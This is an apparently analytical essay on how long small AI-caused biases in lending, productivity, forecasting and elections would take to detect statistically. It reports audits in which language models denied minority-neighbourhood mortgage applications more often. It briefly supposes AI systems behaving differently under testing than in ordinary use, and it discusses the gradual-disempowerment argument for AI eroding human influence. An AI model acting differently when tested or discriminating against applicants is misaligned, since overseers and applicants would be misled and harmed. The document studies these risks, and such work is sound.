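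Spiro first asked three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. All three overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the design-effect formula, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit as the number of models grows.) If forecasters relied on such models, the forecasters' errors would not cancel.

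To test whether they did, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, and compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. Forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But both people and models tend to be right more often than not, so forecasts that move towards the truth will also tend to move towards the models. A regression separates the two:

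change in forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The last coefficient means that when the models were 10 percentage points above the community, the community moved 0.23 points towards them, in addition to its movement towards the outcome. The coefficient's standard error is 0.025 and its 95% interval is −0.027 to 0.073, so it is not significant. The study's MDE is 0.063 for a one-sided test and 0.070 for the two-sided test used elsewhere in these calculations.

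Spiro's claim in the summary that movement towards the truth fully explains the shift is stronger than the interval allows. The coefficient for the outcome itself is 0.061, and the interval for the models' coefficient includes that value. The study therefore cannot rule out a pull towards the models as strong as the pull towards the truth. Elsewhere in the paper, Spiro writes more carefully that the data rule out neither zero nor a meaningful effect.

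The paper also states that about 500 questions would be enough to detect the observed effect of 0.023 with 80% power. That number is too low. The observed effect is little more than a third of the MDE, so by the inverse-square rule, detecting it takes about 7.3 times as many questions as the study had, or roughly 1,300. A two-sided test would need about 1,660. With 500 questions, the one-sided test would have only about 46% power.

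Even the figure of 1,300 questions assumes that the true effect equals the estimate, the same assumption that makes after-the-fact power unreliable. If the true coefficient were 0.01, the test would need about 6,900 questions. Nobody can collect more questions of this kind by waiting, because they must have been open in November 2022. A larger sample would have to come from looser selection rules or other forecasting sites.

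Other features of the design also make a small effect harder to find. The second forecast could come as little as two months after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters would have been consulting it. The models that supplied the answers did not exist yet, so the study measures movement towards the answers of later models. The community forecast is a median, which hardly moves if a minority copies a chatbot. Metaculus users were also far more accurate than any of the three models, so they had less reason to defer to them. Spiro acknowledges the last two points and suggests testing less expert forecasters, or giving AI assistance to a random half of them.

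A third test in the paper compared the pattern of people's errors with that of the models across five subjects, including technology, health and geopolitics. The correlation was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. With only five subjects, the correlations are too imprecise to show that forecasters had learned to correct for the models' mistakes. Under the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.93 to 0.80, and Spiro's own test of the change gives a P value of 0.92.

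### An effect that showed at once

An effect of AI on scientific writing became obvious very quickly. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 15 million abstracts of biomedical papers published from 2010 to 2024. It adapted its method from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during the pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. The paper compared how often each word appeared after ChatGPT's release with how often it would have appeared if earlier trends had continued.

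*Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024) found that words typical of language models, such as "delving", had become far more common in abstracts. It concluded that researchers had used a language model on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, or about 200,000 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts*. The effect on vocabulary was larger than the pandemic's. The paper's first version appeared in June 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT was released.

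An invented example shows why the detection was so fast. The figures above imply about 1.5 million abstracts a year. Suppose a word normally appears in 0.1% of them, or 1,500 abstracts, and changing fashions make this number vary by 10%, or 150, from year to year. Suppose also that a language model puts the word into 3% of the abstracts it edits. If authors use the model for only 1% of abstracts, the word appears in about 435 more abstracts, nearly three times the yearly noise. If they use it for 10%, the word appears in about 4,350 more, or 29 times the noise. In the lending example, the change in approval rates is one-fifth of the noise.

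The signal is strong because the word was rare beforehand and the model uses it much more often than people do. Adoption was also fast, so the effect rose steeply and one year of data was enough. Many such words rose together, so a coincidence in the history of any single one hardly matters. The database also includes millions of earlier abstracts, which can be used to estimate what would have happened without AI.

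The kind of word also helped to identify the cause. During the pandemic, the words that suddenly became common were mostly nouns connected with the disease, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", which reflected a new research topic. The later change was in style, across papers on unrelated subjects, and it began when a tool that writes in that style became widely available. In the employment data, by contrast, a fall in hiring caused by AI looks much like one caused by something else.

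Kobak and colleagues detected AI use, which is easier than detecting whether AI changes what authors report. Suppose that a language model makes an abstract 1 percentage point more likely to present its results as positive. If authors use it for 13.5% of abstracts, the share of positive abstracts rises by only 0.135 points. There is no reason to expect positive abstracts to be rare or their share to be especially stable without AI, either of which would make the shift easier to detect. Detecting it would take about 55 times as many abstracts as comparing AI-edited abstracts with unedited ones. That comparison would need a record of which authors had used a model, because excess words can be used to estimate how many abstracts were edited but do not reliably identify which ones.

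## Estimates of how long a small AI bias could stay undetected

The waiting times below are calculated from an assumed bias and a stated amount of noise, not measured. They are for 80% power and a two-sided 5% test. They also assume that the observer knows when the bias began and chose the outcome before looking at the data. An observer who had to search through many dates and outcomes would need a stricter test and would wait longer.

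### A bias of 0.1 points in lending

Suppose lenders decide 5 million applications a year and approve 70% of them. They then adopt an AI system that lowers the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points, which means 5,000 additional refusals a year. These round numbers are close to real ones. According to the CFPB, US lenders received 5.3 million home-purchase applications in 2023, and from 2018 to 2021 about 70% of each year's applications ended in a loan. (The earlier example used an approval rate of 91%, which leaves out applications that people withdrew or never completed.)

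We assume for now that the observer knows the old approval rate exactly. The time needed to detect the bias then depends on what else changes the rate and on what the observer can compare it with.

| Assumed situation | Calculated requirement |
|---|---|
| Only chance in individual decisions | 1.65 million decisions, or about 4 months |
| Economic swings of 1 point from year to year | 784 years |
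| A comparison group that leaves noise of 0.1 points a year | About 8 years |
| A paired test in which 2% of pairs get different decisions | About 157,000 pairs |

The four-month figure is calculated as if every decision were an independent draw with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.46. The observer then needs 7.84 × 0.21/0.001² decisions, or about 1.65 million. The four-month figure would be right only if nothing except the AI system could change the approval rate and the observer saw each decision as soon as the lender made it. The FFIEC (2026), a council of US financial regulators, published the 2025 mortgage records in June 2026, so an outsider waited about 17 months to see decisions from January 2025.

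If swings in interest rates and house prices move the approval rate by 1 point in a typical year, the wait is 7.84 × (1/0.1)², or 784 years. (An earlier calculation also gave 784 years, for noise of 0.5 points and a past rate that the observer had to estimate. The two differences happen to cancel.)

The 1-point swing is an assumption, and in the CFPB's figures for 2018 to 2023 some outcomes vary less than that and others vary more. The approval rate for home purchases has a σ of 0.5 points, which gives a wait of about 200 years. The share of home-purchase applications that ended in a loan has a σ of 2.2 points, mostly because it fell to 65% by 2023, and the wait is about 3,700 years. For refinancing, σ is 8 points and the wait is about 50,000 years. Each σ is based on only six yearly values, so these waits are rough, but all are far too long to be useful.

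The eight-year estimate assumes that the difference between the two groups' approval rates has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. If each rate has a standard deviation of 1 point, this requires a correlation of 0.995 between them. At a correlation of 0.99 the wait doubles to 16 years, and at 0.9 it is 157 years. Published groupings are not matched nearly as closely as the eight-year estimate requires. Ordinary mortgages of moderate size and mortgages backed by the Department of Veterans Affairs had similar denial rates from 2018 to 2023, but the gap between them still had a standard deviation of 0.28 points, which gives a wait of 60 years. Comparing individually matched lenders might shorten the wait.

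The paired test does not require years of waiting. Lenders receive 157,000 applications in less than two weeks, and a university team could run each one twice. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran 267,936 evaluations of mortgage applications on a single graphics processor, using four small openly available models. They took 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied and gave each model two versions of each, keeping everything about the applicant the same. One version described the applicant's actual neighbourhood, where most residents belonged to an ethnic minority or many were Asian. The other described a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level.

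Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. A test needs at most about 160 pairs to detect a gap that large. Agarwal and colleagues would have needed about 19 times as many applications to detect a gap of 0.1 points, if 2% of decisions changed. The gaps they found may be larger than those for typical applicants, because a small change in the prompt matters most in borderline cases and the models saw no credit scores.

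### A step in productivity growth

Productivity growth is the yearly percentage change in output per hour of work. If AI raised or lowered it by 0.5 percentage points for 20 years, output per hour would end up about 10% higher or lower than otherwise, which is a large economic effect.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has published growth rates for every year from 1948 to 2021. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, from a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, adds a fall of 1.5% in 2022. Together they cover 75 years, ending in the year ChatGPT was released. Average growth over that period is 2.1%, with a standard deviation (σ) of 1.51 percentage points. An observer who knew the true past average would need 7.84 × (1.51/0.5)², or about 72 years, to detect a 0.5-point step. Rounding σ to 1.5 gives 71 years.

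But the observer has to estimate the past average from those 75 years. With m years before the change and n after it, the variance of the before-and-after difference is

σ²/m + σ²/n

Waiting longer reduces only the second term. Even with unlimited later data, the standard error cannot fall below σ/√m. For 80% power the step has to be 2.8 standard errors, so the smallest step that the observer can ever expect to detect is

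2.8 × σ/√m

With 75 past years and a σ of 1.51, a step smaller than 0.49 points cannot be detected with 80% power, however long the observer waits.

A step just above the smallest detectable size takes far longer to detect than the simple formula implies. That formula gives the wait, n₀, when the past average is known. If the average has to be estimated from a past record of length m, the wait is n₀/(1 − n₀/m).

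| Step in productivity growth | Calculated wait, past average known | Calculated wait, 75 past years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 286 years | Never |
| 0.5 points | 72 years | About 1,500 years |
| 0.75 points | 32 years | 55 years |
| 1 point | 18 years | 23 years |
| 1.5 points | 8 years | 9 years |

The estimate of 1,500 years is very sensitive to small changes because 0.5 is so close to the floor. Leaving out 2022 lowers σ to 1.46 and the wait to about 700 years. The BLS table, from 2022, gives growth in 2020 as 2.4%, but FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a closely related official series updated in December 2025, gives 5.5%. Using that value raises σ to 1.56 and the floor to just above 0.5 points, which makes the step undetectable. Allowing for autocorrelation raises the floor more, to 0.57 points, even though the estimated φ is only 0.15. The safest conclusion is that the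 existing record is too short to detect a half-point step reliably.

The three years of data since 2022 provide little evidence about whether growth has changed. Growth averaged 2.4% from 2023 to 2025, 0.3 points above the earlier average, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 2.1. Recent figures are also subject to revision. BLS raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 by 0.7 points, to an annual rate of 2.1%. A revision of that size to one quarter changes growth for the whole year by less than 0.2 points, which is still a sizeable part of the step the observer is trying to detect.

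The same floor undermines the eight-year estimate for lending. Lenders have reported mortgage data in their present form only since 2018. If they had adopted the AI system at the start of 2024, the observer would have six earlier years of data. Even with a comparison group that left only 0.1 points of noise, the floor would be 0.11 points. That is slightly above the bias, so the observer would never detect it. With 20 earlier years of data, detection would take 13 years.

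### A slow ramp

Suppose instead that AI changes an outcome by 0.02 points a year and the outcome's yearly noise is 1 point. The formula for a fitted trend gives a detection time of about 62 years if the years are independent and about 89 years if φ is 0.5. By then the outcome would have shifted by 1.2 points in the first case and 1.8 points in the second.

Estimating φ also adds uncertainty. If the value of 0.5 came from 75 yearly observations, the formula from Weatherhead and colleagues gives a 95% range of roughly 68 to 116 years around the estimate of 89.

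These waits assume that the observer uses only data from after the ramp began. An observer who also knew the earlier level exactly, and knew that the outcome had been flat, could fix the starting point of the trend line and would need about 39 years with independent noise. Few social outcomes are flat, however. An observer who had to estimate the earlier trend from 75 past years, then compare it with the later trend, would need about 81 years. Ramps also have a detection floor. With 75 past years, a ramp of less than about 0.015 points a year could not be reliably detected however long the observer waited.

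If the shift stopped growing after 20 years and stayed at 0.4 points, the shortest of these waits would rise from 39 years to about 62.

### Noise in three real series

FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* contains yearly US unemployment rates since 1955. The American Presidency Project's *Presidential Election Margin of Victory* lists the winner's popular-vote lead in each election, from which one can work out the Democratic lead over the Republicans. The table compares these two series with productivity growth. The last two columns are calculated from the measured σ and φ, assuming AR(1) noise.

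| Series | σ, in points | φ | Wait for a 0.5-point step, past average known | Smallest step the past record allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, 1948–2022 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 97 years | 0.57 points |
| Unemployment rate, 1955–2022 | 1.6 | 0.70 | About 450 years | 1.3 points |
| Democratic lead in presidential elections, 1948–2020 | 10.7 | 0.17 | About 5,100 elections | 8.2 points |

Unemployment and productivity growth have nearly the same σ, but a small bias would take more than four times as long to detect in unemployment. High unemployment usually lasts for several years, so 68 years of data provide only about as much information as 12 independent years.

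Using a comparison group can make much smaller effects detectable. The household survey comparison by Massenkoff and McCrory could detect a rise of about 1.4 points in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers. That equals 0.35 points across the whole labour force, far below the 1.3-point rise needed for detection in the national series. The comparison took only about three years of data, but it misses any rise that both groups share.

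Elections are the hardest case because they are both infrequent and noisy. The floor of 8.2 points is larger than the popular-vote margin in any election from 2000 to 2020. The estimate of φ comes from only 19 elections and is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the floor would still be 6.9 points if φ were zero. A researcher would not rely on the national margin alone, because polls, local results and surveys of individual voters contain much more information.

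### Limits of the climate comparison

Climate scientists can estimate the average, the size of the noise and its memory from simulations without human influence, so their estimates don't depend on the short observed record. Nobody can rerun society without AI, so an observer has to estimate all three values from a few decades of real history. The uncertainty in the average creates the floor.

Because σ is uncertain, an estimated wait may be too long or too short. With 75 independent values, the 95% interval for the σ of productivity growth runs from about 1.3 to 1.8 points, so the wait for a half-point step with a known past average could be from 53 to 102 years. But short records tend to understate φ, so the true waits are probably longer than the calculated ones. Seventy-five years are also too few to rule out long memory, which would lengthen the waits further.

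Climate models predict both the noise and the signal, meaning the approximate size and pattern of the warming that a known rise in greenhouse gases should cause. An observer looking for AI bias may not know its direction, and the amount of AI use is poorly recorded. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure of 38% for the share of mortgage lenders using AI in 2024, but their uses included sorting documents, so the figure does not show how many decisions AI influenced.

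The comparison with climate is too pessimistic in one respect, because a lender can run controlled experiments, which climate scientists cannot do on the Earth's atmosphere. Randomised or paired tests can shorten the time needed to detect a bias from centuries to weeks.

### When the average or the noise changes

All the step calculations assume that the outcome's average would have stayed the same without AI, but average US productivity growth shifted three times before the release of ChatGPT. BLS's *Changes in nonfarm business productivity, 1947-2008* (2009) describes a slowdown from the early 1970s to 1995, followed by an upward shift. Averaging the yearly figures gives growth of 2.8% from 1948 to 1973, 1.5% from 1974 to 1995 and 2.8% from 1996 to 2006. BLS puts the average for 2007 to 2019 at 1.4%. Each shift was at least 1.3 percentage points, more than twice the step in the example.

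Choosing the dividing years after seeing the data makes such shifts look somewhat sharper than they were. Even so, the shifts make the estimated effect depend heavily on the baseline. Growth from 2023 to 2025 was 0.3 points above the average since 1948 but 1.0 points above the average for 2007 to 2019, so the recent baseline makes the apparent effect about three times as large. If a shift unrelated to AI happens at about the time of adoption, more years of data make the estimate more precise without removing the error. A shift in the opposite direction to a real effect could hide it indefinitely.

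The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* reports speculation about a rival explanation for the productivity gains of 2025 and 2026, which is that they reflect changes in the status of immigrant workers. If official benchmarks leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working, the statistics will count too few hours and overstate output per hour.

The amount of noise also changes over time, which can shorten the wait. Productivity growth had a σ of 1.7 points from 1948 to 1983 and 1.3 from 1984 to 2022. If the calmer pattern continues, detecting a half-point step with a known past average takes about 53 years instead of 72. But an observer who discards the earlier data has only 39 past years left, which raises the floor on detectable steps from 0.49 to 0.58 points. The change is larger in presidential elections. The Democratic lead had a σ of 3.3 points from 2000 to 2020, which cuts the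 wait for a half-point step to about 350 elections if elections are independent. However, six elections are too few to show that the calmer pattern will last.

Gaps and changes in the data delay detection, usually by a modest amount. According to Michigan Labor Market Information, the household survey behind the US unemployment rate did not take place in October 2025 because government funding had lapsed, so yearly averages for 2025 cover only 11 months. The set of lenders that report mortgage data also keeps changing. It grew to 5,113 in 2023 but had shrunk to 4,782 by 2025.

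### Models that are replaced within months

The eight-year estimate holds only if the bias stays the same throughout, but AI companies release new models every few months. If a lender uses each model for one year, and the comparison group leaves 0.1 points of noise, that year of data gives a 17% chance of detecting a bias of 0.1 points.

If the replacement model has a bias of the same size in the opposite direction, the two cancel in the long-run average. A series of unrelated biases would look like extra noise in the national data. No lasting shift would build up for a long record to reveal, although each model would still have treated its own applicants wrongly.

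If the bias carries over in full to each replacement, the wait is still eight years. If each yearly replacement keeps only 64% of its predecessor's bias, the bias fades faster than evidence accumulates, and the chance of detecting it never exceeds about 26%, even if the observer weights the years optimally.

The mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues tested four models, one of which was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that its developers had trained further for financial work. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, the gap in denial rates was 20.6 percentage points in the original model and 13.1 in the financial version, or 64% as large. Mistral-7B, a model from a different company, had almost no gap in its decisions. A lender using Llama would have removed nearly all of the bias by switching to Mistral, but kept most of it by switching to the financial version. A model with further training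 differs less from the original than a newly built one does, so the 64% may overstate how much bias survives an ordinary replacement.

Models from different companies can share errors, as the high correlations in Spiro's forecasting study showed. Spiro suggests this may be because companies train their models on much of the same internet text and then adjust them in similar ways using human feedback. If so, switching suppliers might not remove a bias.

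However, a high correlation does not by itself show a shared bias. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. For example, many models get difficult questions wrong, so some overlap in errors is unsurprising. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give different answers about the same individuals. A replacement model could therefore have different biases, but the paper adds that ordinary training often does not produce this variety unless developers aim for it.

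### Growing adoption

If AI decided only 38% of applications, a bias of 0.1 points in its decisions would lower the national rate by 0.038 points. With yearly swings of 1 point, detecting the bias would take about 5,400 years instead of 784.

Gradual adoption of AI lengthens a short wait for detection proportionally more than a long one. Suppose a group of lenders hands AI another tenth of its decisions each year until AI makes all of them after ten years, while a comparison group uses no AI. With 0.1 points of noise, the wait rises from 8 years to about 14. The same transition would add only about six years to a wait of 784 years.

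Adoption can also make the bias detectable sooner if lenders give AI more influence over each decision, for instance by letting it refuse applicants when it previously only sorted their documents. The bias in the national rate would then grow faster than the share of lenders using AI. But wider adoption also removes the comparison groups of lenders that don't use AI. If nearly all lenders adopt it within five years, an estimate that needs eight years of comparison can never be completed.

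### Responses to monitoring

A small bias may never show up in an aggregate rate if people adjust their decisions to keep that rate on target. For example, a lender that aims to approve 70% of applications may loosen its rules whenever the rate falls to 69.9%. If lenders did this, the national approval rate would show no shift, however long the record, but the AI system could still be refusing applicants whom loan officers would have accepted. To detect the bias, an observer would have to look at who gets the loans.

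If lenders test their systems and fix every bias above half a point, the remaining biases are small and take much longer to detect. Paired tests would be less informative if a system behaved differently during tests than in ordinary use, and the observer would have to go back to slower methods.

Monitoring can also speed up detection by creating better records. Agarwal and colleagues report that Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy many US mortgages from lenders, have issued rules requiring lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. These records could give researchers the adoption dates they need to compare early and late adopters.

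Telling a model to be fair is a less reliable response. When Agarwal and colleagues told the models to ignore neighbourhood demographics or to follow fair-lending law, the gaps did not consistently shrink, and some grew. A lender that added such an instruction after an audit found bias could therefore make the bias larger, though also easier to detect.

Bias can also appear in an outcome that nobody is measuring. US lenders have to report their reasons for denying a mortgage, and applicants can use these to see what to fix before they apply again. Mistral-7B made almost the same decisions for both versions of an application. But when it denied both, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of 15 comparisons. Tracking approval rates would not reveal that difference, however long the record.

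## Whether an effect too small to detect can still matter

A 784-year wait to detect an effect is a practical problem only if the effect does serious harm in the meantime. There is a reasonable case that it doesn't, because farms, firms and households already cope with ordinary fluctuations, and a much smaller shift may require no new adjustment. Hawkins and Sutton argue that major climate impacts, such as widespread crop failure, mostly begin once a change leaves the usual range. By the same reasoning, Mahlstein (2012) suggests that species in climates with very little year-to-year variation may be more vulnerable to small shifts. On this view, the shifts that matter are large relative to ordinary fluctuations, which also makes them the easiest to detect.

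A lasting shift far inside the normal range can still matter, because people experience it on top of year-to-year variation. Suppose a system copes with any year up to two standard deviations worse than the old average and fails in anything worse. If yearly values follow a bell curve, it fails about once in 44 years. A lasting shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the bad direction raises that to once in 35 years, or 26% more failures. On his blog, Hawkins calls society and ecosystems only "somewhat adapted" to natural variability.

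A systematic effect also accumulates because, unlike ordinary fluctuations, it does not reverse. In the lending example with five million applications a year, a bias of 0.1 percentage points adds 5,000 refusals every year, or 100,000 over twenty years. The lending market may absorb these refusals with little change, but that does not help a household that cannot get a mortgage.

The effect may also be concentrated in one group. If all 5,000 refusals went to a group that submits 2% of applications, that group's approval rate would fall by five points, while the national rate would fall by only 0.1 points. With yearly noise of one point, the group's fall would stand out in its first annual figure, if that figure were published.

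A rare harm can affect many people when a system is widely used. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential was most common for beliefs about reality, where it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At half that rate, 100 million conversations would include 50,000 such cases. The study mostly measured potential harm, since the researchers could rarely see what users did next. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average, so satisfaction scores would not have revealed the problem.

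### Total harm before detection

How much harm accumulates before a test would find the effect? Suppose first that harm is proportional to the shift, so that a shift of one percentage point lasting one year does one point-year of harm. With a known past average and independent years, detecting a step of size δ with 80% power takes 7.84σ²/δ² years. Multiplying by δ gives the total harm by that date:

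7.84 × σ²/δ

A smaller step does more total harm before it is detected. With noise of one point, a step of 0.5 points does about 16 point-years of harm in that time, and a step of 0.1 points does about 78. The smaller step does a fifth of the harm each year but goes undetected 25 times as long.

For a ramp of b per year, harm grows with the square of the waiting time, n, and totals bn²/2. Inserting the detection time for a fitted trend gives about

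10.4 × σ^(4/3) × b^(−1/3)

This formula assumes that the observer has to estimate the starting level. If the observer knows it exactly, the constant falls to about 4.1. Either way, a ramp one-tenth as steep does about 2.2 times as much harm before detection, while a step one-tenth as large does ten times as much.

These totals assume that the effect would continue for as long as detection takes, which is hard to believe of an AI system and a wait of 784 years. Over a fixed period of T years, a very small step has little time to do harm, and a large one is soon found. The step that does the most harm before its detection date, or before the period ends, is the one that reaches 80% power exactly at the end:

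δ = 2.8 × σ/√T

Over 30 years with noise of one point, that is a step of 0.51 points, which causes about 15 point-years of harm, or roughly 770,000 refusals in the lending example.

A test in year 30 would detect that step four times out of five, so it is the largest step that could plausibly go undetected. The largest step that the test would miss at least half the time is 1.96σ/√T, or 0.36 points. The worst step, measured by its harm multiplied by the chance that the test misses it, is slightly smaller, at about 0.3 points. All three are well above the 0.1 points in the lending example.

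### Discounting and harm that is not proportional

Many economists give less weight to harm further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a permanent step of size δ causes a total harm of δ/0.03, so a smaller step causes less total harm. The table compares the three ways of counting, in point-years, with noise of one point.

| Step | Wait for 80% power | Harm before detection | Harm before detection, within 30 years | Harm before detection, discounted at 3% |
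|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 784 years | 78 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 points | 125 years | 31 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 points | 31 years | 16 | 15 | 10.2 |
| 1 point | 8 years | 8 | 8 | 7.0 |
| 2 points | 2 years | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |

Discounting has much the same effect as a fixed period. The worst step is about 2.5σ√r, where r is the discount rate. This is 0.43 points at a rate of 3% and 0.25 points at 1%, so the worst step is smaller when the rate is lower.

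The ranking also depends on how fast harm rises with the size of the shift. If yearly harm is proportional to δ^k, the total harm before detection is proportional to δ^(k−2) for a step and b^((k−2)/3) for a ramp. At k = 2, where doubling the shift quadruples the yearly harm, both exponents are zero and effects of every size do the same total harm before detection. Smaller effects do more total harm if k is below 2, and larger effects do more if k is above 2, even though they are detected sooner.

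In the extreme case, a shift does no harm until it reaches a threshold. If the threshold equals one standard deviation of the noise, a step large enough to do harm takes at most about eight years to detect, and smaller steps do no harm. This is the strongest version of the argument from adaptation, but it holds only if the threshold applies to the average. If the threshold applies to individual years, as in the example of the failing system, even a small shift makes failures more frequent.

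### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that incremental AI progress could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and government, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The paper observes that these societal systems serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who might refuse an order.

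AI could remove firms' and states' dependence on people. Those that replace people with cheaper or more capable AI would outcompete those that don't, so each would have a reason to do the same. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. The usual remedies could shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxed AI profits to pay an income to people who had lost their jobs, it would no longer need their taxes, but they would depend on its payments. In the worst case, people could no longer secure even basic necessities.

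Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about incentives and does not depend on the changes being statistically undetectable. They say people would "not necessarily" notice and stop the loss of human influence, mainly because pressure in one system spreads to the others and makes resistance difficult. They also say that rapid growth could mask this loss. More years of GDP data would not reveal it, because GDP does not measure influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) comes closer to the statistical claim. It warns that subtle decreases in human control might go undetected until people have already ceded authority.

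The main objection to the argument about incentives is that people would still own things. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, points out that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. The likely result is extreme inequality, with a few people keeping power. The notes add that handing decisions to AI systems could be an improvement if they reliably pursued human interests. In *Also very rough response*, one of the paper's authors replies that ownership depends on a state to enforce it, and that formal power can become hollow. For example, Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objects that the way kings lost power wasn't subtle, since it involved rebellions and executions.

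That history supports Jedlička's (2026) broader criticism, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes a problem worse but leave out the feedback that slows it, such as political opposition and open conflict. People may also react to what they expect AI to do, well before it does it. This makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, although the opposition could still fail.

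The claim that nobody would detect the change faces a different objection, because the formula for ramps implies that a shift that ends up very large cannot stay hidden in the noise. If losing control corresponds to a change of five standard deviations in some measure of human influence, spread evenly over 20 years, a trend test would reach 80% power after about 12 years. Some of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, also start near zero, so their growth would be obvious early, as was the growth of language-model vocabulary in scientific abstracts.

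*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* likewise argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. But a warning in year 12 leaves only eight years, or less if the change is accelerating, and the warning requires somebody to have recorded the right measure from the start. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* adds that people tend to assume some other institution will correct the problem, although the declining need for human participation weakens all institutions at once. The measures may also be ambiguous. A rising share of decisions made by AI could mean that people are losing influence or that they have better tools, and Kulveit and colleagues list telling the two apart as an open research question.

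### What to report instead of "no effect found"

A researcher with a nonsignificant result can say which effects the data rule out. In the first lending example, it would be useful to report that the data are incompatible, at the 5% level, with a fall of more than 0.54 percentage points (about 21,600 additional refusals a year), but that a smaller fall can be neither confirmed nor ruled out. Stating the limit in refusals helps readers judge whether it is reassuring.

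*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, calls this kind of result a "bounded absence". For one comparison, its interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, and it concluded that any effect was smaller than 0.4. It also disclosed that the 195 test items in the calculation came from only 75 prompts. If items from the same prompt were complete duplicates, the interval would reach about −0.48 and the bound would fail.

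To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test with a margin set in advance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) illustrates this with an invented trial of a reading app. The school district decides beforehand that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost. With 100 pupils in each group, the estimated gain is 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.58. The gain is statistically significant, but the interval includes values both below and above 0.2, so the trial does not establish whether the gain is large enough to justify the cost.

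Equivalence tests need slightly more data than ordinary ones. For an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero, the margin must be about 2.9 standard errors, compared with 2.8 for the minimum detectable effect. A study too weak to detect an effect of a given size is therefore also too weak to show reliably that the effect is smaller. If the app had no effect, the district would need about 430 pupils per group to show that its effect was negligible. With yearly noise of one point and a known past average, showing that a lending bias is below 0.1 points would take about 856 years, even if there were no bias.

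The result of an equivalence test depends largely on the choice of margin. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains that the test has little power if the margin is too small, and that a claim of equivalence is meaningless if the margin is too large. A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the data can make it just wide enough to contain the confidence interval. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, recommends asking independent experts or the people affected what is the smallest effect they would consider important.

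Fitzgerald also tested 135 claims of no effect published in leading economics journals by reproducing 876 estimates behind them. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed an equivalence test, depending on the margin and method, even though the margins were lenient. Researchers in an accompanying survey typically considered a failure rate of 11% to 13% acceptable but predicted 35% to 38%, so they already distrusted many of these claims.

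One of the lenient margins was 0.2 standard deviations. For individual mortgage decisions with a 91% approval rate, that is 5.7 percentage points, or 57 times the bias in the lending example. A harmful bias could therefore be classed as negligible under a conventional margin from another field. The margin for an AI system has to be based on how many people the system affects and what happens to them.

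Precise null results deserve more attention than they usually get. Abadie shows in *Statistical Non-Significance in Empirical Economics* that with large datasets a nonsignificant result can be more informative than a significant one, because few economists expect an effect to be exactly zero. This applies to a randomised comparison of millions of applications, but not to twenty yearly averages, however many applications each average contains.

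### Weighing false alarms against misses

Someone who has to decide whether to act cannot always wait for a conclusive result. The usual 5% significance level fixes the rate of false alarms but not the rate of misses. Lakens (2019) quotes the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who wrote in 1957 that the level should depend on the circumstances of each problem. *Justify Your Alpha* describes two ways to set the level this way, either by minimising the combined rate of false alarms and misses or by balancing the two.

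Suppose an observer has ten years of data after an AI system's introduction, yearly noise of one point and a known past average. The standard error is 0.32 points. If the system lowers the outcome by 0.5 points, an ordinary 5% test misses it 65% of the time. Acting whenever the estimated fall exceeds 0.25 points would make the false-alarm rate and the miss rate both about 21%.

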